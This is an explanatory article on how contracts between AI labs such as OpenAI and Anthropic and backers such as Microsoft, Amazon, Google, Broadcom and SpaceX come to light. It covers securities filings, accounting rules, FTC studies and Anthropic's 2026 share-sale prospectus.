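# Disclosure of private agreements between AI labs and their backers

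## What do AI labs and their backers agree in private?

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They rely on larger technology companies for money and computing power. A lab's backers are the companies that provide either or both, often in return for equity, revenue or rights to its models. The contracts between them set out who owns what, who may use the models, and the conditions for providing money and chips. Most of these contracts start out private. Outsiders learn about parts of them through securities filings, merger reviews, compulsory orders, lawsuits and AI safety laws, and the rules differ on what a company must hand over and who may read it.

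Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have funded Anthropic since 2023. Much of what outsiders know about the general structure of these three partnerships comes from a study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, which compelled the five companies to supply documents. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), public reports at the time said Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that by November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google, plus $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

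### Why labs need cloud and chip companies

A lab needs specialised chips both to train a model and to run it for users, which is called inference. Both jobs involve vast numbers of parallel calculations, which ordinary processors handle poorly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design their own AI chips, and in January 2025 the FTC found that customers could use these chips only through the designer's own cloud service. Google's chips have since become available by other routes. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reported that Google is only one of the providers due to supply Anthropic with capacity on them from 2028. Nvidia sells its chips to outside buyers, but its widely used programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia hardware, so a lab that wants to change suppliers may have to rework its software. The chips also need data centres, fast networks,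 cooling and a lot of electricity.

Few young companies could pay for all this computing themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. A year later the share had fallen to 55%, but revenue had grown much larger, to $16.3 billion.

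Capacity is also scarce in the short run. A lab cannot train its next model on chips that are serving today's customers, and Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* describes this trade-off as central to competition between labs. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that fast consumer growth had hurt the reliability and performance of its model, Claude, especially at peak hours.

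The backers have their own reasons to sign. In documents that the FTC obtained, one cloud company listed the chance to win a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another document suggested that the company could lose little on the hardware, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build advanced models itself.

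### One company in several roles

A single deal can cover spending, investment and distribution, as did the one Amazon and Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technologies, including several generations of Amazon's chips. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, with up to $20 billion more to follow. They also agreed to offer Anthropic's full developer platform inside Amazon's cloud, under the customer's existing Amazon account and bill. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and distributor, and it also develops competing models.

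*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft fill the same four roles for Anthropic. Nvidia has a narrower role as an investor whose chips reach Anthropic through cloud companies, and it does not sell access to Claude.

These roles give a backer mixed incentives. As a shareholder, Amazon gains from any increase in Anthropic's sales. As a cloud company, it gains most when those sales run through its own data centres, and as a model developer, it may lose a customer to Claude. Which interest prevails in a dispute depends on the terms of the agreement, so it can't be inferred from the size of the investment.

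### The main kinds of term

A backer can hold equity, which is a share of ownership. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement, as Zinner reported from the documents Anthropic filed before its share sale. A backer can also hold a right to profits. As of January 2025, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, and FTC staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of ownership Microsoft had.

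A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free notes that did not convert because converting them would have pushed its stake in Anthropic above a 12% cap. When the notes fall due, Amazon may recover the money by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements, Zinner explains, so the loan and the commercial contracts have to be read together. Broadcom, a chip designer, has committed $42 billion in notes that only cover the rent an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for equipment, so Anthropic receives no cash from them. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

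Voting shares let their holders vote on directors and other shareholder decisions, while non-voting shares carry only the economic interest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class A share has one vote, and a Class N share has none except where the law requires it. Class N holders are mainly "strategic business partners", and their shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

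A compute commitment is a promise to buy a set amount of computing capacity, and the lab often must pay whether or not it uses that capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end either agreement only after a serious breach that the supplier fails to remedy. Other commitments are much looser. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, but once an initial period ends in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Zinner warns against adding such figures together, since some are firm minimums and others can be cancelled or depend on capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver.

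Revenue sharing gives a backer part of what the lab earns. According to press reports, all three partnerships that the FTC studied had such terms, including a share of what labs charge software developers for direct access to their models. Distribution fees have a similar effect. When a customer buys Claude through one of the big cloud platforms, Anthropic pays the platform's owner a fee.

Exclusivity terms reserve something for one backer. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. Parity is a weaker commitment that obliges a lab to treat its backer at least as well as it treats itself or others. The FTC found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the backer's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers.

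An intellectual property licence lets a backer use what the lab has made, which may include its models, source code and training methods. Several partnerships gave cloud companies access to some of these core technologies, and some also let them test the technologies or sell products based on them. Such rights can depend on events. For example, under the "AGI clause" in the Microsoft-OpenAI agreements, the parties' rights would change if artificial general intelligence was reached.

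Information and consultation rights let a backer learn of the lab's plans or comment on them. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. When it gave up the seat, an OpenAI spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information and OpenAI would hold regular meetings with stakeholders. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. In an account of the study published alongside the report, FTC staff quoted one backer describing the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

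Funding agreements can make later payments conditional, so a headline investment figure can include money that a lab has yet to earn. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but access depends partly on revenue targets, and Google may defer money tied to them. Amazon will provide further money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Zinner puts the total of those steps at $15 billion, less than the $20 billion in the April announcement, though the two figures may not cover the same instruments.

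### Private companies, reporting companies and what is "material"

A private company in the United States has no general duty to publish its accounts or contracts. It raises money from a limited circle of investors, who bargain for whatever information they want. A company that lists its shares or sells them to the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. It must then file public quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose certain major events. Anthropic went public in November 2026. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company closed the sale two days later (Anthropic, 2026).

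Before Anthropic's own filing, outsiders had to study the company partly through the accounts of its listed backers. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, but Amazon did not disclose what percentage it owned. Estimates based on Amazon's filings ranged from the mid to high teens. Anthropic's filing later revealed the 12% ownership cap and the loans that the cap did not cover.

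Even a reporting company does not have to publish everything. The main test is whether a fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when voting. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same standard to people buying and selling shares. For events that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, the Court weighed how probable the event was and how much it would likely affect the company.

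Materiality therefore depends on the size of the company. A $10 billion contract could decide whether a young lab survives but barely affect the accounts of a backer many times its size. The test is also based on what matters to investors. A right to use a model months before its release might greatly concern an official worried about misuse but matter little to someone valuing the shares.

The same idea applies to redaction. SEC rules let a company black out parts of a contract before publication if they are not material and the company treats them as private or confidential. Rijo found that Anthropic's published contracts omit chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, among other items.

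### Public disclosure and confidential filing

Public disclosure means publication that anyone can read, whereas a confidential filing gives information to an authority that must keep it from the public. A document can be filed confidentially first and made public later. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft of its registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and filed the statement publicly on 26 October, so for almost five months SEC staff could review terms that prospective investors could not see.

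Other information stays confidential permanently. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions, and officials may not publish these notices. The FTC's studies are partly public. The agency can demand documents under section 6(b) of the FTC Act and publish findings in the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its staff therefore anonymised or combined much of what they learned about the AI partnerships, so the FTC often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming the companies.

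### Who wants to know, and what

A lab might promise in a contract to release each new model on its backer's cloud no later than anywhere else.

To value the promise, investors would ask how much revenue the cloud channel brings, what fees come out of it, and whether the lab can meet its other obligations to the same backer. They care about the whole set of contracts because missing a target in one may cut off funding under another.

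Competition authorities, such as the FTC or the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, would look for influence over the lab and harm to rivals. The FTC singled out access to scarce chips and engineers, the cost to a lab of switching suppliers, and the sensitive information a backer gets about a lab it also competes with.

Safety authorities are the public bodies that test advanced models or enforce AI safety laws. They would want to know who can use a powerful model, including before its release, and whether the lab can still delay, restrict or withdraw it. The release promise matters to them because it might prevent a lab from trying a new model first with a small group of its own customers.

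Members of the public, and the journalists and researchers who inform them, have a broader interest in who controls the technology and who profits from it. They may also want to check a lab's public commitments against its private ones. They cannot order anyone to produce a contract, as an authority can, so they depend on what companies, courts and regulators publish.

Seven main routes carry information about these contracts out of the companies that sign them.

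| Route | Who receives the information | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular securities reports | Anyone | A company reports to the SEC, and the matter is material or a specific rule covers it |
| Registration statement for a share sale | The SEC, at first often in confidence; then anyone | A company prepares to sell shares to the public |
| HSR notification | The FTC and the Justice Department, in confidence | A planned acquisition exceeds legal thresholds and no exemption applies |
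| Merger review outside the US | The competition authority, which may publish a decision | A deal may meet that jurisdiction's test for a merger |
| FTC 6(b) order | The FTC, which may publish parts | The Commission votes to conduct a study |
| Lawsuit | The parties and the court; anyone, for unsealed documents | A party demands documents or files them as evidence |
| AI safety law | A safety authority; anyone, for some documents | A lab's model meets a legal threshold, or a serious incident occurs |

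## What must a listed backer tell its shareholders?

Listed companies that deal with a private lab must report their side of the dealings, so some of the lab's business can become public through their filings. How much becomes public depends on the rules about new agreements, regular reports, ownership stakes, related parties and large customers.

### New agreements

Public companies use the SEC's Form 8-K to tell shareholders about important events without waiting for the next quarterly report. Under Item 1.01, a company that signs a material agreement outside the ordinary course of its business must disclose it within four business days, name the other parties and briefly describe the material terms. A backer may not have to report a contract with a lab under this rule, because the deal may not be material to a large company or because selling computing capacity is a cloud company's ordinary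 business.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation. Microsoft announced the new terms in a blog post on 28 October. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025), dated the next day, attaches the post under Item 7.01, which companies use to give all investors the same information at once. The form has no Item 1.01 entry. Microsoft "furnished" the post instead of "filing" it, which spares a company one kind of liability for misleading statements, though the general ban on securities fraud still applies.

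Shareholders therefore got the news quickly, but Microsoft chose what to include. *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2025) noted that Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion and that OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, and McKenna, who writes about auditing, complained that the post mentioned a revenue-sharing agreement without explaining how it worked.

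### Annual and quarterly reports

A listed company also files an audited annual report, Form 10-K, and three unaudited quarterly reports, Form 10-Q. Besides the accounts, these must cover the company's business, its main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. Managers have a lot of discretion in deciding how much detail that requires.

In its annual report of July 2025, Microsoft told shareholders that it held rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, that OpenAI's developer interface ran only on Azure, and that the two companies had "reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements". The short passage, which Usvyatsky and McKenna reproduced, included no prices, percentages or end dates. Microsoft does not attach its OpenAI contracts to its annual report either.

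### The equity method

The financial statements can reveal more, because some accounting rules require figures. An investor with significant influence over another company, but not control, must generally use the equity method, which means recording its share of that company's profit or loss as its own, even if no cash changes hands. Under US rules, an investor is presumed to have such influence once it holds at least 20% of the voting shares.

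The recorded value of the stake starts at what the investor paid, then rises with the lab's profits and falls with its losses, rather than following the stake's market value. In June 2026 the recorded value of all Microsoft's equity-method investments was $12.0 billion, although eight months earlier Microsoft had valued its OpenAI stake alone at more than ten times that amount.

The method can also produce a gain when an investor's percentage falls. Suppose an investor owns 40% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, a stake worth $4 billion on paper. New investors then put in another $10 billion, and the first investor's stake drops to 30%. That stake is now 30% of $20 billion, or $6 billion, so the first investor books a $2 billion "dilution gain" without having sold anything. Microsoft recorded a gain of this kind after OpenAI's restructuring. Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About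 OpenAI* (2026) explains that Microsoft's stake was worth more even though it owned less of OpenAI.

Microsoft uses a more complicated variant, called hypothetical liquidation at book value, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of ownership. Each period, it calculates what it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets to its owners at book value. The change since the previous period is Microsoft's gain or loss.

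Outsiders have used these figures to estimate the results of OpenAI, which does not publish its own. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) reported one such estimate for the three months to September 2025. These estimates usually divide Microsoft's loss by its ownership share, so they depend on the loss and share used. Dividing Microsoft's $4.1 billion loss from OpenAI in that quarter by the 32.5% stake it held before OpenAI's latest funding rounds gives about $12.6 billion. Neither the $11.5 billion nor the $12.6 billion estimate is reliable to the nearest billion, because Microsoft does not simply multiply OpenAI's loss by its percentage stake.

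A backer's accounts can also stop showing a lab's losses, even while those losses are growing. As Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense* explained, an investor stops recording losses once they have reduced the stake's recorded value to zero, unless the investor commits more money.

Different accounting rules usually apply to smaller holdings. If the shares have no market price, the investor may carry them at cost and adjust the value when the company that issued them sells similar shares to someone else. A new funding round can therefore produce a large gain for existing investors, but shareholders learn little from it about how the lab is doing. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, so a second private lab had begun to affect its results.

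### Related parties and large customers

Two further rules cover trade between a backer and a lab. The first, ASC 850, is the US standard on related parties, who might agree to terms that strangers would not. It requires a company to describe its material dealings with related parties, give the dollar amounts and state what each side owes the other. Every equity-method investee counts as a related party.

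The second requirement concerns dependence on a few buyers. If one customer brings in 10% or more of a company's revenue, the company must disclose the amount and the part of the business that earned it, although the accounting standard lets it withhold the customer's name. Microsoft had revenue of $331.8 billion in the year to June 2026, so its threshold was about $33 billion.

### The $4.7 billion line

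In its accounts for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 June 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported a loss of $4,725 million on a line called "other, net". Microsoft explained in a note that this mainly reflected losses on equity-method investments, "including OpenAI", but gave no separate figure for OpenAI. The loss on the same line was $1,319 million in fiscal 2024 and $223 million in fiscal 2023.

Jonathan Weil, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and former financial analyst, found it "baffling" that Microsoft had avoided disclosing such basic details, according to TipRanks' *Microsoft’s disclosures on OpenAI stake scant, WSJ reports* (October 2025). He argued that OpenAI was by definition a related party because Microsoft used the equity method for it, yet Microsoft neither identified it as one nor disclosed their dealings under that heading. In November, according to Thurrott's *WSJ: Microsoft is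 Still Not Meeting Its Financial Disclosure Requirements*, Weil added that the "other, net" line combined gains and losses from various sources, so the loss from OpenAI might be larger or smaller than the total.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) finally listed the earlier losses from OpenAI separately, at $4,763 million in fiscal 2025 and $1,482 million in fiscal 2024. The 2025 loss is very close to the old line item, but the 2024 loss is about 12% larger than the line item that had mostly contained it.

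Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, told Weil that the company's financial statements "comply fully with generally accepted accounting principles" and that an independent firm audits them. Shaw did not go into the accounting, but Microsoft has a reasonable defence. ASC 850 covers only material dealings, and the fiscal 2025 loss from OpenAI was about 4% of Microsoft's pre-tax income. Microsoft's auditor, Deloitte, has since given a clean opinion on accounts covering fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026.

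The defence has two weak points. SEC staff guidance from 1999 accepts 5% as a first rule of thumb for materiality but warns companies against relying on a percentage alone. Investors had obvious reasons to care about OpenAI beyond one year's loss, because so much of Microsoft's AI business depended on it. More importantly, the loss measures how Microsoft's stake performed, whereas the related-party rule covers transactions such as cloud sales. Microsoft had not published its sales to OpenAI, so outsiders could not judge whether they were material.

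Microsoft later adopted Weil's definition almost word for word. In its 2026 annual report, Microsoft explained that OpenAI was a related party because it was an equity-method investee. OpenAI was also an equity-method investee in 2025, so the definition can't explain why Microsoft said nothing earlier. The only possible explanation is that the amount was immaterial, and Microsoft has still not published the fiscal 2025 sales figure needed to check this.

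### What changed after the restructuring

Disclosure improved in steps over the following nine months.

| Report published | Microsoft's stake | Money paid in | Gain or loss from OpenAI | Revenue from OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, July 2025 | No figure | No figure | Within a $4.7 billion loss | No figure | Microsoft; Usvyatsky and McKenna |
| Quarterly, October 2025 | About 27% | $11.6 billion | $4.1 billion loss in the quarter | No figure | Usvyatsky and McKenna; Thurrott |
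| Quarterly, April 2026 | About 27% | $11.8 billion | $5.9 billion gain over nine months | No figure | Om.co |
| Annual, July 2026 | About 25% | $11.9 billion | $6.5 billion gain in the year | $24.1 billion | Microsoft |

In October 2025, Microsoft first distinguished the money it had promised from the money it had paid. It had committed $13 billion in total, but Usvyatsky and McKenna pointed out that only the part already paid enters the accounts. Anyone calculating Microsoft's return on the investment needs the amount paid and, ideally, the date of each payment, but Microsoft did not provide the dates.

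The gain from the restructuring was large enough to distort Microsoft's results. Microsoft (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had added $7.6 billion to its net income for the quarter, after reducing it by $939 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Microsoft now also reports its profits without gains and losses on OpenAI, which lowers net income for fiscal 2026 from $133.7 billion to $128.8 billion. This helps shareholders see how the rest of the business performed and gives them a separate figure for OpenAI, which they lacked when Weil first complained.

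Microsoft's biggest step toward disclosure came in its annual report of July 2026. It disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the year, including revenue-sharing payments, and said that OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion on 30 June. OpenAI accounted for about 7% of Microsoft's revenue, below the 10% threshold for large customers, and Microsoft confirmed that no single customer had crossed that threshold. Without the related-party rule, Microsoft could have left the OpenAI revenue figure out of its accounts.

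The amount owed is roughly three months' worth of the year's revenue from OpenAI, while Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. The note is too brief to show whether OpenAI was paying late. The balance could also be high because sales grew during the year or because revenue-sharing payments follow their own timetable.

The public evidence does not show what most influenced when Microsoft disclosed the revenue. In *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* (August 2026), Yang (杨) reported on a research note in which Usvyatsky suggested that the timing might be connected to OpenAI's preparations for a share sale. This is plausible, since Microsoft would look odd if OpenAI's filings described their dealings in more detail than Microsoft had. But the transactions could also have grown too large to treat as immaterial, and Weil's columns had put pressure on the company.

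### What the 2026 annual report leaves out

The $24.1 billion includes both payment for computing, which Microsoft must build data centres and buy electricity to provide, and a share of OpenAI's sales, which costs Microsoft much less to earn. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the total covered both but did not break it down, according to Yang. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, called the split a key open question and said he would think better of the business if more of the money came from services.

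Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on OpenAI's business either, and the margin is hard to work out from the company's wider accounts. *The Wall Street Journal* complained in August 2026 that Microsoft reports Azure's growth rate but not its quarterly revenue in dollars, its costs or its profits. Thurrott's *WSJ Again Sounds the Alarm on Microsoft’s Lack of Transparency* recounted that the newspaper contrasted this with the detail Microsoft gives on Xbox and LinkedIn. Each of those businesses brought in less than OpenAI did in fiscal 2026.

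Others have estimated the missing figures. In April Microsoft (2026) put its AI revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion. Bloomberg used that rate and its reported growth to estimate AI revenue of about $34 billion for the full financial year, which would mean that OpenAI supplied around 70% of it. The 70% figure assumes that Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays it as AI revenue, which outsiders cannot confirm. Even a much lower share would make Microsoft's AI business heavily dependent on one customer that it partly owns.

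The related-party note has other gaps. ASC 850 requires amounts for every year shown in the income statement, which is three for Microsoft, but Microsoft gives revenue from OpenAI only for fiscal 2026. It gives no figure for its payments to OpenAI, although its 2025 report described the revenue sharing as reciprocal. Elsewhere, Microsoft puts commercial revenue from services that customers have contracted for but not yet received at $678 billion, without showing how much of it depends on OpenAI. A shareholder worried about whether OpenAI can afford the $250 billion it promised would want to know that amount.

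### SpaceX and a still-private Anthropic

SpaceX, a smaller company that owns large data centres as well as rockets and satellites, disclosed far more about a single contract in May 2026. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it publicly filed its registration statement on 20 May, five months before Anthropic published one.

SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage, which also states that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over the full term. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly price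 to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026).

Under the terms SpaceX described, the exit right meant that it could count on only 90 days of payments at any given time, not the headline figure. At the full rate, those payments come to about $3.75 billion. Anthropic's position was no more secure, because SpaceX, which develops its own competing models, could withdraw the capacity with three months' notice.

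SpaceX had little choice about disclosing the contract, because nobody could sensibly value the company without knowing how large a customer Anthropic was and how easily it could leave. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* (2026), and Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year would equal about 80% of that. SpaceX's AI division had also just made an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter.

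Even so, SpaceX deleted a building cost from its registration statement before the public filing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The data firm PitchBook saw an earlier draft, which put the cost of building the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Readers could have combined that figure with the contract price to make a rough estimate of SpaceX's profit on the contract.

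The May description was also soon out of date. By the time Anthropic published its own filing, the deal was far larger and neither side could use the 90-day exit right until early 2027. The parties may have changed that right when they enlarged the deal, or SpaceX may have simplified it in its summary. Either way, shareholders learn much less from a short description in one party's filing than they would from the contract.

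### Too small to report

If Microsoft had signed the same contract with Anthropic, its shareholders might never have learned the price. Payments of $15 billion a year would be less than 5% of Microsoft's revenue, well below the threshold for disclosing large customers. The related-party rule would not require disclosure either if Microsoft's stake was too small to give it significant influence.

How a backer structures its stake therefore affects what it has to disclose. Amazon, whose ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12%, is below the level at which accountants presume significant influence. Non-voting shares make that presumption even less likely. A backer can have significant influence in other ways, for example through a board seat or a lab's dependence on its technology, but deciding whether it does requires judgement rather than a simple percentage test. A lab might rely on one backer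 for most of its computing without that backer ever having to report their contract.

All these rules protect the shareholders of the company that files the report. In a single 2026 document, Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI and told its shareholders that it had no related-party dealings likely to materially affect its liquidity or access to capital. The two statements are compatible because Microsoft's operations generated $182.9 billion of cash that year. OpenAI, by contrast, could face a crisis if it lost access to Microsoft's computing.

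Listed backers are even less likely to disclose terms that have no price. Microsoft warned in general terms that its AI strategy depended partly on outside partners, and that changes to those contracts or to its access to their technology could hurt its products. But it also said that its research and product development were "not materially dependent on any single license or other agreement" with a third party. If that is right, Microsoft's shareholders need not be very concerned about the licence to OpenAI's models, even though it determines which company besides OpenAI can use them. Microsoft published some of the licence's conditions in October 2025, in the blog post whose contents it was free to choose.

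## What becomes public when a lab sells shares?

A contract too small for a backer to report may be one of the largest a lab has signed. When the lab sells shares to the public, it must judge its contracts against its own size, so many more of them become material. In its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic disclosed the amounts, dates and exit rights of deals that its backers had described briefly or not at all.

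### From confidential draft to final prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, risks, finances and owners. Buyers can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in it, even if the company made an honest mistake. This makes a registration statement more reliable than a blog post or press release.

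When Anthropic announced its confidential draft in June, it had not yet set the price or number of shares. The confidential stage lets a company respond to comments from SEC staff before it publishes anything. The company must publish its registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it markets the shares to investors. If it abandons the sale before publishing, the drafts stay confidential.

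Some of Anthropic's terms became public at the start of October, more than three weeks before the public filing, when KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* described the loan based on the unpublished prospectus.

Readers had 23 days between the public filing on 26 October and the pricing of the shares to study a prospectus of more than 300 pages and 33 attached documents. Anthropic amended the filing three times in that period. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out on 2 November, a second amendment on 10 November, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, two days before the final prospectus.

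### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, noted that Anthropic left the totals blank in the table of contractual commitments in the October version of its prospectus, so readers added up the parts they could find. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. The final prospectus listed about $900 billion of commitments, according to Zinner. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.

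The amounts for individual suppliers also changed. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google rose from $114.5 billion in October to $121.3 billion in the first amendment. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), part of a newsletter that compares company filings, reports that the minimum for Microsoft rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus. It puts Anthropic's rent to Broadcom at about $125.2 billion over five years. Rijo had counted $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases in October, but the two figures may cover different sets of leases.

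| Supplier | Amount | Until | Main condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | Sean; Zinner |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | Zinner |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered | Cape Fear Advisors; Zinner |
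| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027 | Zinner |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year term | Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion towards rent | Cape Fear Advisors; Rijo |
| Several providers of Google's chips | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Cost depends on delivery, pricing and deployment | Zinner |

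Figures like these help readers check earlier reports, but don't always settle whether those reports were right. The press had reported that Anthropic committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years, far more than the minimum in the prospectus and over a shorter period. Zinner could not tell whether the two figures covered the same agreements, so did not treat the prospectus as a correction.

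The prospectus also shows how vulnerable Anthropic is to a fall in demand. Herrera and Kahn reported that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned investors that it must increase revenue quickly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. This pressure might also make a lab less willing to delay a model, but the prospectus presents it as a financial risk.

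### The contracts behind the figures

A company must also attach certain documents to its registration statement, including its charter and material contracts. These exhibits are listed in Item 601 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of rules on what companies disclose outside their accounts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.601 (Item 601) Exhibits*, they form part of the registration statement itself. Readers can check an attached contract directly, whereas readers of SpaceX's description of its Anthropic deal had to rely on the company's summary.

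Anthropic's 33 exhibits included a chip lease, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and agreements on the rights of its founders and of a trust that elects most of its board, according to Rijo. Others were more routine, such as office leases and employee share plans.

#### Broadcom's notes

The largest financing document, dated 31 March 2026, governs up to $42 billion in notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom instead of paying rent. The interest rate is usually 9%, but it rises to 13% for any note issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

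The interest compounds quarterly, so if Anthropic repays nothing, a note of size *P* at annual rate *r* grows to *P*(1 + *r*/4)^*n* after *n* quarters. After five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. Investors could not have calculated this from the $42 billion limit alone.

On 20 November, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, so it is now a shareholder as well as a lessor and potential lender.

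#### Google's and AMD's conditional money

The Google agreement shows how a lab's funding can depend on its sales and on its other suppliers. Anthropic could draw on the further $20 billion only if it reached the revenue targets and met conditions under certain computing agreements with third parties. Zinner reported that Anthropic had exceeded the targets in the past and had drawn none of the money by 30 June. Rijo put the amount that Google could tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. The $10 billion difference matches the value of the preferred shares that Google bought under the same agreement.

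Google has now provided half of the remaining $20 billion by buying shares alongside the public offering. The agreement gave it an option to do this, with any purchase reducing its later funding by up to $10 billion, and Google used the option in full. AMD, a chip designer, had promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Its $2.5 billion purchase in November counts towards that promise.

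Google and AMD therefore supplied $12.5 billion that they had already promised conditionally. Anthropic no longer has to meet targets to receive that money. Adding the November purchases to the earlier funding commitments would count the $12.5 billion twice.

#### The ownership caps

Google's agreement also caps its stake in Anthropic at 14.99%, compared with 12% for Amazon, but each investor can waive its own cap. The caps therefore give Anthropic little protection against a growing shareholder and probably exist mainly for the investors' benefit. The size of a stake, like the lack of voting rights, can also affect whether an investor must notify merger authorities.

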